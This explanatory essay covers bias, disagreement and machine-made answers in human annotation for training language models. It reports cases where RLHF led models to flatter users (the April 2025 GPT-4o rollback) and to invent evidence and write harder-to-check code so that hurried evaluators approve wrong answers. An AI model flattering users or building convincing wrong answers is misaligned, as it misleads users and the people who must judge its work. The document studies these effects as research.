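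Bias from instructions is harder to remove by randomising, because instructions partly define the right answer. Volkov and colleagues first told their annotators to label every visible object in a photograph. Some labelled objects a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing. This relabelling found several categories in 33% of the photographs, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier ones, and the team attributes the difference to its original instruction. A requester who sees only the finished labels might mistake the effect of different rules for disagreement about the photographs.

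Tired annotators may make more slips, which is noise, or they may all start to favour answers that are quick to read, which is bias. Giving each annotator the items in a different order stops the judgements they make when tired from falling on the same items. It doesn't help if tired annotators favour the same kind of answer on every item.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain may have an effect of this kind, leading annotators who work for long periods under stress or read distressing material to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They demonstrate only the arithmetic of such an effect. Suppose people normally split evenly between two answers, but strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting one, and 20% of the comparisons come from annotators under strain. The comforting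 answer then wins 53% of the time (50 + 0.2 × 15), however many comparisons the company buys.

Annotators who share an employer and a schedule also provide less information than the same number of independent annotators. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between the judgements of people in the same group is 0.1. The standard correction for grouped data divides 1,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation increases random error but doesn't change the size of the bias.

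Training can magnify even a small bias. A win rate of 53% corresponds to a difference of 0.12 in the reward model's scores. At the theoretical best balance between score and drift, the odds of the favoured answer rise by a factor of e^(0.12 ÷ β), where β sets the penalty on drift. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for summaries, which gives a factor of about 11. Real training may stop well short of that balance, so this figure shows only that a three-point bias isn't necessarily harmless.

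Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from annotators, and all their figures are illustrative. Reports of low pay, insecure contracts, heavy workloads and poor support come mostly from content moderation, where people review violent and abusive posts. These reports don't measure how such conditions change anyone's comparisons. The main proposed test is whether a person's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material. It would need records that only AI companies and their contractors hold.

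What people have heard about a product can also affect their ratings. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people do three tasks with a chatbot: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Each person first read a page that described the model accurately, as a more advanced model or as an older one. On a scale from 1 to 7, people expected the model's intelligence to be 5.46 when it was oversold and 4.79 when it was undersold. Using the model narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

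The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people had actually used. The quality of a person's work also did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Whether the model had met their expectations did predict that change, but the two questions measure nearly the same thing. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and it agreed with human raters only weakly, about as well as they agreed with one another.

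Hiding the model's name is the obvious remedy, and Arena, a public leaderboard, already does so until people have voted. Morabito and colleagues warn that their results cast doubt on public leaderboards, but their study didn't test votes cast with the names hidden. Some voters may still recognise a model from its style, and a company can't hide whose model people are rating in its own app.

### Length, confidence and flattery

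People who compare two answers often reward qualities that are easy to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved faulty answers that were assertive, flattering or long-winded. These preferences are partly reasonable, since longer answers often contain more useful information and knowledgeable people often sound confident. They become a bias when they lead people to favour a long or confident answer that is no better than the alternative.

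A reward model can favour longer answers even if its training data contain no information about quality. Wu swapped the winner and loser at random in half of the comparisons, which left no information about which answers people preferred. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.39 for the resulting model, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the unaltered data. Label noise therefore doesn't always produce random scores, because a model that can't learn people's preferences may instead score answers by a simple feature of the text.

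Researchers can correct for length by comparing answers of similar length or by adding a term for length to the scoring formula. But this can also remove credit for real quality, as in the study by Spangher and colleagues. Confidence is harder to correct for because researchers can't count it as they count words.

Flattery is harder still, because the same reply can be flattery to one user and a fair judgement to another. A model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear is usually called *sycophancy*. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues (2023), which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. They also describe the mathematical argument of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which is roughly that training makes a model more agreeable if, among the answers it already tends to write,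 the agreeable ones get higher scores on average. A slight preference for flattery among annotators is enough, because training keeps pushing the model in that direction.

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI withdrew a version of it within days because it was too flattering. The company had released the update to its GPT-4o model over Thursday and Friday, 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

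The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards used in training. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, but it published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

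Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests, which looked good, and tried it on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' response. That response was weak evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic. Users who tend to click thumbs-up on agreeable answers will probably also like an agreeable model in a trial, so the trial could easily share the bias of the training data. The experts' doubts came from a different kind of judgement, but they were few and hard to express as a number.

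OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the figures look good. Tests can catch faults that somebody has already thought of, but for others the company has to rely on testers to notice something odd and on managers to believe them. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, since users who click right after an answer don't yet know whether the advice will turn out well.

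### Judges who cannot check the work

A careful annotator who isn't swayed by flattery can still approve a wrong answer if checking it would take too long. Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval makes this problem worse. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another task, a model wrote a computer program, and people had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

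For the reading task, the researchers trained two models, one using a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other using a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a trial had shown that people usually tried only a few simple ones. After training, approval rose by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points on the two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points on programming, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

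The models' wrong answers had become more convincing. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' approval rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Arena-based reward, and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the other reward. The trained models picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers and gave consistent arguments for them. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

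Asking more people can make this problem worse. Suppose five people judge each wrong answer independently. If each person has a 41% chance of approving it, the majority will approve it about 33% of the time. If that chance rises to 65.1%, the majority will approve it about 77% of the time. Under these assumptions, majority voting would reduce wrong approvals before training on approval and increase them afterward.

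The conditions were unfavourable to the evaluators, who had three minutes to check passages of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and in programming the researchers had chosen a reward that imitates a hurried check. But many paid annotators do work under time pressure, and the Arena-based reward was an ordinary one that nobody had designed to encourage deception.

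Later work supports the same conclusion but adds less direct evidence about people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48%. In a product recommendation test, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and statements that were true but misleading. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation. It treats persuasive but wrong answers as a distinct style that becomes the best strategy once the reward contains people's biases, so a model may switch to it abruptly. Its evidence is the result of Wen and colleagues, where approval rose by 9.4 points while measured correctness changed by −1.8, so it doesn't add a second experiment.

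The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could judge these questions well given enough time. Wen and colleagues consider such groups too expensive for large-scale training. They also tried to detect misleading answers from the model's internal activity, using a method that had been almost perfect at recognising a model deliberately trained to write faulty programs. The method did no better than chance on their own models.

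### Who the annotators are

Attentive, well-paid annotators who are able to check every answer can still differ from the people whose judgement the requester wants. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. If such annotators dominate the pool, a moderation program trained on their labels will learn to leave some abuse in place and remove harmless posts by Black users.

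Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite research showing that language datasets tend to match the judgements of Western, white, younger and college-educated people. Recruitment rules can narrow the pool further. Morabito and colleagues accepted only fluent English speakers in the United States. Volkov and colleagues had annotators from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia, and warn that the team had to learn about objects such as the abaya, a loose robe worn in parts of the Muslim world, from the internet.

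Annotators from different backgrounds may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the question won't reveal this, because each person will answer consistently. Replacing "helpful" with separate questions about accuracy and tone can reveal it, but the requester then has to decide how much each one counts.

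A requester who knows where the annotators come from can correct an unbalanced sample by weighting their answers, as opinion pollsters do. Suppose half of a website's visitors live in each of two countries, but 80 of the 100 annotators live in the first. In the first country 60% prefer photograph A to photograph B, and in the second only 30% do. The unweighted vote gives A about 54% (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30), although only 45% of the visitors prefer it. Giving each country half the total weight corrects the result, but each of the 20 annotators from the second country then counts four times as much as one from the first. This unequal weighting makes the average as noisy as one from 64 equally weighted people.

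Weighting can correct only for characteristics the requester has recorded, and only when each group has enough annotators. If the 20 people from the second country are all students in its capital, weighting their answers means using their taste to represent the whole country's.

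## When annotators disagree and none of them is wrong

In the two-country example, photograph B wins after weighting, with 55% of the visitors preferring it. The other 45% prefer photograph A, and they haven't made a mistake, so no method of correcting errors will change their answers.

### Four causes of disagreement

The simplest cause of disagreement is a *slip*, such as pressing "cat" for a dog. A second look usually reveals it. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset called VariErr that uses this test. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether one followed from the other and explained their answers in writing. Later, all four judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid. An answer was probably a slip if the annotator who gave it rejected their own explanation the second time, and is probably a reasonable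 reading if that annotator and the others all accepted the explanation.

An *ambiguous item* leaves out information that annotators need to label it. In one VariErr pair, someone says "yeah i can believe that", and the question is whether "I agree with what you said" follows. Two annotators thought it did and two thought it was unclear. The test for ambiguity is to supply more context, such as the rest of the conversation or a larger copy of a blurred photograph, and see whether the answers converge.

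People may also *understand the question differently*. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some annotators, for example, take "helpful" to mean easy to act on. If people agree once each meaning has its own question, they were disagreeing only about what the word meant.

Disagreement that remains after these checks is a *real difference of taste or value*. Each person's answer should stay the same on another day and under different wording, and it should fit their answers to related questions. Testing this requires going back to the same people, which most requesters never do.

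A joke that offends some readers can involve all four. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people read a joke about a religious custom and 30 call it offensive:

- 3 misread the punchline
- 5 took it for a sincere insult, because nobody told them that the comedian belongs to the religion
- 10 weren't offended themselves but thought that somebody might be
- 12 understood the joke and the question, and were offended

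Further checks could change the first 18 answers but not the last 12. Suppose 15 of the 100 readers belong to the religion the joke is about, and 10 of them are among those 12. Then two-thirds of the religion's members find the joke offensive, compared with 2 of the other 85 readers. A majority vote would record only "not offensive".

Such disagreement is common. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used social media comments that people had rated for toxicity. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", annotators disagreed with one another 35.9% of the time.

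### One answer or the whole spread

People who want one answer per item point out that someone has to act on the answer. A moderator must either remove a comment or leave it up. Gordon and colleagues criticize majority voting, but they too ask what a moderator should do when 60% of annotators find a comment toxic. A single answer key also makes scores easy to compare, since "92% correct" means the same for every program tested on it.

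A company may also have a policy that it wants annotators to apply. The InstructGPT researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases, said they were aligning the model to "our preferences". If annotators disagree about how to apply such a policy, some of them have misunderstood it or the policy is unclear. Coyne adds that this arrangement leaves the company clearly responsible for what its system does.

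Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued for keeping annotators' differing answers in "Truth Is a Lie" (2015). They called it a myth that every item has one true answer or that disagreement is a sign of bad work. They treated disagreement as information about the item. Barbara Plank (2022) calls it "human label variation" and argues that it matters when researchers collect data, train models and test them. Leonardelli and colleagues cite both papers among those that favour preserving disagreement in datasets.

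Training a model on combined preferences discards annotators' disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that the model then earns the same reward for a decisive answer whether annotators agreed or were deeply divided. Discarding disagreement can also inflate a program's test results. Gordon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5, once the test properly counted the labels of people outside the majority.

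Dataset makers can satisfy both sides by publishing the individual labels, since anyone who wants the majority label can compute it from them. If only the majority label is published, users can't recover the individual ones. HelpSteer2 at first contained only average scores and later included the individual judgements too. The main reason to withhold such data is to protect the annotators' privacy.

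### Training on soft labels

A *soft label* records the share of people who gave each answer. If 60 of 100 people call a blurred photograph a dog and 40 call it a cat, the soft label is 60% dog and 40% cat. The program's loss on this photograph is

−(0.6 × log *predicted chance of dog* + 0.4 × log *predicted chance of cat*)

A program that gives "dog" a probability of 99% has a loss of 1.85. The lowest possible loss is 0.67, which comes from predicting exactly 60% and 40%. If "dog" were the only label, raising its predicted probability would always reduce the loss.

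Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected soft labels for 10,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, each only 32 pixels wide. Mechanical Turk workers each sorted 200 photographs into ten categories for $1.50. The collection, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgements, about 51 per photograph. At that rate of pay, the labels cost about $3,800 before Amazon's commission, whereas one label per photograph would have cost $75.

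The researchers trained eight kinds of neural network on these photographs, once with soft labels and once with the single official labels. On ordinary test photographs, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a much less familiar set, which included zebras that the networks should class as horses, they raised it from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks trained on soft labels were also much less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right.

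The networks trained with soft labels were also somewhat harder to fool. Peterson and colleagues made small pixel changes designed to cause mistakes. Under a simple attack, accuracy averaged 24.5% with soft labels and 20.8% without. Five of the eight networks improved, two got worse and one stayed the same. A stronger attack reduced accuracy to 1% with soft labels and 0% without, so "more robust" in the paper's title is true but makes the gain sound larger than it was.

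CIFAR-10H is little help in studying differences in taste, because most of its disagreement comes from tiny, unclear pictures, which the researchers chose partly because people's answers would vary. Soft labels also don't separate doubt from mistakes, since two accidental clicks on "cat" out of 50 look the same as a 4% chance that the picture shows a cat. About 30% of the photographs accounted for most of the uncertainty, so instead of buying 51 labels for every picture, a requester could start with a few each and buy more only where people disagree.

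### Predicting each annotator's answer

A soft label shows how many people disagree but not who they are. The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, which Leonardelli and colleagues organised, had one task for predicting each item's soft label and another for predicting each annotator's answer. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for sarcastic replies, ironic posts in nine languages, paraphrased questions and the VariErr sentence pairs.

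The organisers scored predicted soft labels by their distance from the real ones. If 60% of people call a post ironic and the program predicts 80%, it is off by 0.2 for "ironic" and 0.2 for "not ironic", a total of 0.4. On rating scales, the penalty also grows with the size of the error, so predicting 5 instead of 6 gets a smaller penalty than predicting 1. The maximum penalty depends on the scale, so scores on different datasets are not always comparable.

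The winning system, Opt-ICL, was a language model that read as many of an annotator's earlier answers as possible before predicting the next one. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, which used ten earlier answers per person. All three leading teams predicted individual answers first, then combined them into soft labels. Earlier answers helped Opt-ICL a great deal, while details such as age and gender hardly helped. However, another team with a smaller model found nationality and ethnicity useful.

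Predicting individual annotators' answers was still hard. On irony, Opt-ICL got 28.9% of them wrong, compared with 31.6% for a program that always gave the most common answer. On the VariErr pairs, the best system cut the error rate from 34.5% to 12.4%, but the same four people had labelled that whole collection and written explanations that the system could read.

Opt-ICL's soft labels for irony were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the simple baseline. Some of that error is unavoidable because each post had only about five labels. If 60% of people would call a post ironic, the share in a random sample of five will differ from 60% by an average of 17 points. The competition also tested only annotators whose earlier answers were in the training data, so its results don't measure how well these systems would predict a new annotator's labels.

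### Sixty for short answers, forty for long

Suppose 60 of 100 people always prefer short answers from a chatbot and 40 always prefer long ones. A reward model trained on their comparisons will score short answers higher by log(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41. With a drift penalty β of 0.05, training that reaches its theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of a short answer by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. A chatbot that wrote short answers half the time before training would then write them 99.97% of the time.

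For a chatbot that can't tell its users apart, always writing short answers is the best policy, since it satisfies 60 people out of 100. Writing short answers 60% of the time and long ones 40% would match the user's preference only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). To do better, the chatbot needs some information about the user.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean information that affects people's choices but that the reward model never receives. They proved that, with enough comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the usual training ranks answers by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others.

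A Borda count leaves out how much people care. In one example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 users find this information a nuisance worth −1 point each, and 20 gain 20 points each. Including it brings a net benefit of 320 points, but it loses the comparison by 80 votes to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

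Borda counts can reward dishonesty too. Suppose the chatbot can also write medium-length answers. Sixty people rank the lengths short, medium, long, and the other 40 rank them medium, short, long. Short answers win 60% of comparisons with medium ones and all comparisons with long ones, for an average of 80%. Medium answers average 70%. If the 40 pretend to like short answers least, the average for short answers falls to 60% and medium answers win.

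Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, described for example by a mean and a spread. The chance that A beats B is then

Φ((*mean of A* − *mean of B*) ÷ √(*spread of A*² + *spread of B*²))

This is Thurstone's formula, except that each item has its own spread. An answer that some people love and others hate should get a wide spread.

They tested this *distributional preference learning* on comparisons people had made under two sets of instructions, one about helpfulness and one about avoiding harm. The reward model's input did not show which instructions applied. The version with a mean and a spread attributed 11% of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on the helpfulness data alone, 23% on the harm data alone and 47% on the mixture, which showed that the method had detected the missing context.

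The researchers then scored each answer cautiously, by the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. The best cautious version did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without the cautious scoring, the new models did worse than the ordinary one.

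Caution makes sense when a minority objects to something dangerous. Applied to answer length, it might favour medium answers that are acceptable to everyone but not anyone's favourite. When 100 people split 60–40 in favour of short answers, 60 may firmly prefer short answers and 40 long ones, or all 100 may be undecided and each choose short answers 60% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires several choices from each person.

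### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues let the person running a system decide whose views should count. Their method, *jury learning*, first trains a program to predict how each annotator would rate any comment, much as a film website predicts a customer's ratings. It then works as follows:

1. A moderator fills twelve seats by describing the jurors, for example six women and six men.
2. The program picks annotators at random who fit the descriptions, predicts each one's rating and averages the twelve.
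3. It repeats this with many different juries and reports the middle result.

The program learned from 107,620 comments, each rated five times. The 17,280 raters had also given details such as their race, politics and religion. Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed juries, which had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the dataset would have supplied and changed 14% of the classifications. The program's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same answer.

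The jurors don't see the comment, and the predictions of their votes are based on about 31 ratings per person. Averaging reduces errors about individual jurors, but not a shared error about a whole group. Someone also has to decide how many seats each group gets, and that choice, which jury learning makes visible, can decide the result. In the joke example, a jury with six members of the religion would have about four jurors who found the joke offensive, so it would pass. For half the jury to object, members of the religion would need nine of the twelve seats.

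### Personal reward models

A *personal reward model* predicts what one user will prefer, so the 60 people can have short answers and the 40 can have long ones. It can start from other people's data and adjust to the user's own ratings. A few choices may be enough to learn what answer length a user prefers, but finer tastes need many more. The photograph study by Abe and colleagues used 255 ratings from each person.

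| Approach | Judgements needed | Personal information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Several per item | None |
| Distributional reward model | Ordinary comparisons | None |
| Model of each annotator | Ten or more from each person | A lasting ID and past answers |
| Jury learning | About 20 or more from each person | Also any trait that defines a seat, such as race or politics |
| Personal reward model | From a few to hundreds from each user | The user's own history |

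Removing names gives only limited protection, because a detailed record of somebody's beliefs and conversations may be enough to identify them.

Personal reward models may also reinforce what users already believe. If a user picks an answer that agrees with them over one that challenges them 80% of the time, the agreeing answer scores 1.39 higher. With the same β of 0.05, the best chatbot under this formula would practically never challenge them. Sycophancy is already a problem with one reward model for everyone, and a personal one could learn each user's opinions.

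A company could personalise length and tone while keeping one standard for facts, but tone and accuracy can be hard to separate when a user wants reassurance about a false belief. If a user's preferences are not stable, the model may also adapt to answers the user would not give again.

### Collecting preferences from several countries

These methods need data that shows who preferred what. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, participants filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. They then held up to six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial.

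Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest. The task took about 70 minutes and paid £9 an hour. In total, participants were paid roughly £16,000 for 68,371 rated answers.

PRISM's slider ratings record how strongly people feel, which comparisons don't, but they have the usual weaknesses of ratings, including inconsistency. Among Americans, even the most popular model was the first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the whole population slightly better but suited non-white people worse.

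PRISM is broad but uneven. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) report in *PLURAL* that more than 40% of PRISM's participants came from the United States and Britain. The choice of answers also matters, because people cannot show a preference for long answers if every model writes short ones.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with the answers of 21 models. People disagreed about which answers were better because their values differ. When somebody mentions a loss, for example, some people want comfort that draws on religious faith and others want secular advice. The models' answers in English matched only 41% of people's preferences. That comparison left out cases where a participant chose an ordinary model answer over three specially written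 ones, which may overstate the mismatch.

Asking one model for "four responses that represent diverse values" raised the share of answer sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can study disagreement over the same choice.

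PLURAL infers the preferences of people in 20 countries from their survey answers instead of asking them to compare replies. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 respondents per country from a large, representative survey of values. Language models then turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply the person would presumably prefer and one they would not, which produced about 500,000 comparisons. People in India, Brazil and Japan judged models trained on these comparisons to be more typical of their country's values, but those judgements may partly reflect stereotypes about the country.

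### What annotators are for

Whether to keep a 60–40 split depends on why the company asked people. Coyne's three roles for annotators lead to different choices at each step. The table divides the evidence role in two because evidence about a fact and evidence about public opinion require different methods.

| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
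| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Usually one answer |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Usually one answer |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | The share who give each answer |
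| Authority to decide | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | A fair procedure, such as majority rule, perhaps with extra weight for minorities |

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer a short answer and 40 prefer a long one. If the designers have already decided that they want short answers, the 40 have misapplied the policy. If the company wants to know which length readers understand better, it should ask good judges or test readers' comprehension directly. If it wants to know what the public likes, the result is 60–40, and reporting only "short" would be inaccurate. If the majority has the authority to decide, its vote can settle which length to use, but it doesn't show that the minority is mistaken.

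The annotators' role also affects quality control. Gold questions written by the designers suit annotators who apply the designers' policy. On a representative panel, the same questions could remove people the company recruited for their different views. InstructGPT's recruiters favoured applicants who agreed with the researchers, which fits the extension role, but also asked applicants how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which suggests the evidence role.

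Coyne recommends separating the qualities that annotators judge and choosing the annotators' role for each. Style can follow the designers' preferences, medical accuracy needs knowledgeable people, and offensiveness depends on a community's standards. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a side, Coyne favours giving authority to a representative group. Coyne also classes jury learning as a form of authority, although a moderator who chooses the jury's make-up can easily make it unrepresentative.

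Annotators have authority only if the company accepts their decisions even when it dislikes them. Coyne warns that a company could claim to follow independent judges while keeping most of the control, and so appear less responsible for harm than it is. A company that removes panel members for disagreeing with its staff is still making the decisions itself.

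## Machine answers in place of human ones

The methods described so far all assume that a person produced each answer. But a worker can secretly paste the question into a language model and submit the reply. A developer can openly use a model to label the items instead of hiring people, or have it suggest labels for a person to accept or correct. The resulting datasets may look alike, but they contain different kinds of error.

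### Workers who use a model in secret

The best-known estimate of how often crowd workers submit machine answers comes from a small test on Mechanical Turk around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract and collected 46 summaries from 44 people. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study and summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. The classifier told the two kinds apart 99% of the time. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as at least 50% likely to be ChatGPT's, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely.

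Records of the workers' keystrokes support the estimate. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written. Pasting alone is weak evidence of ChatGPT use, since many workers had copied sentences from the abstract. But of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, the classifier labeled ten as written by ChatGPT.

Even so, the estimates rest on only 46 summaries, so their 95% ranges are wide, at 20% to 45% for the lower estimate and 31% to 61% for the higher one. The researchers also chose a job that is tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports the result as up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers using AI, which generalises from one summarising job to the whole platform.

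Across many kinds of task, AI help seems to be much rarer. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the same people's work on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. Between December 2022 and February 2026, these people made 712,930 submissions and used ChatGPT for 7,100 of them, or 1%. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Requesters approved 99.6% of the assisted work, including all 60 submissions where the instructions clearly prohibited AI.

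The 1% could be too low, because the histories cover only ChatGPT and three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service. It could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT every week.

Asking workers gives a less reliable answer. In a separate survey by Sehgal and colleagues, 11% of Prolific workers said they had ever used AI on a study, and a method that hides individual answers raised this only to 14%. About 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of these weekly users had used it on a study, as in the matched records, the true figure would be at least 43%. Some workers may have forgotten a single question they asked ChatGPT two years earlier.

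The platform matters as well as the task. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 84% of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants for using a language model. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of people working together.

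### Automated respondents

A worker who consults ChatGPT still reads at least some of the questions, but an AI agent can complete a whole survey alone. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that gave coherent answers and passed his attention checks and the tests meant to detect AI. He called such agents a potentially existential threat to online survey research.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that completing one survey from a link is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform that checks identities, devices and past behaviour. They also complained that Westwood had not released his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not show how many agents are doing it.

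Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same survey to AI agents, to participants from seven platforms and to 211 people whom they met in person. One test for agents hid an instruction in transparent text, which an agent reads but a person doesn't see. Another checked for typing that was unnaturally fast or evenly paced. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests, compared with 6% of participants from Prolific and 41% of those recruited through Mechanical Turk.

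An expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that the researchers never caught. Running the agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so using it would have lost money at that price.

Failing a test doesn't prove that an AI agent wrote the response. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific that flagged about 16% of 400 responses on Mechanical Turk and under 1% at twelve other companies. The flagged answers were poor, while chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure, so the study's lead author suspects that old-fashioned scripts produced the flagged answers. Westwood points out that outsiders can't check Prolific's detector.

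*The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Leib Litman traced some apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English, and found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker accounts for sale. The studies agree that Mechanical Turk's data had become much worse than its rivals', but they disagree on how much of the difference was due to AI.

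### Why agreement checks miss copied answers

Copied answers do the same harm as shared mistakes, and they also inflate the agreement figures. In the earlier example, three independent people are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Any two of them agree on 68% of the questions (0.8² + 0.2²).

Now suppose two of them paste every question into the same model, which gives both the same answer and is right 85% of the time. Those two always agree, and the honest worker agrees with each of them 71% of the time (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15). Average agreement rises from 68% to 81%, but the majority answer is now always the model's, so its accuracy falls to 85%.

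If two workers copy their answers from the same model and a third answers honestly, removing the worker who disagrees most would remove the honest one. The Dawid–Skene method would also rate the two copiers as more reliable. Gold questions won't help much either if the model can answer them correctly.

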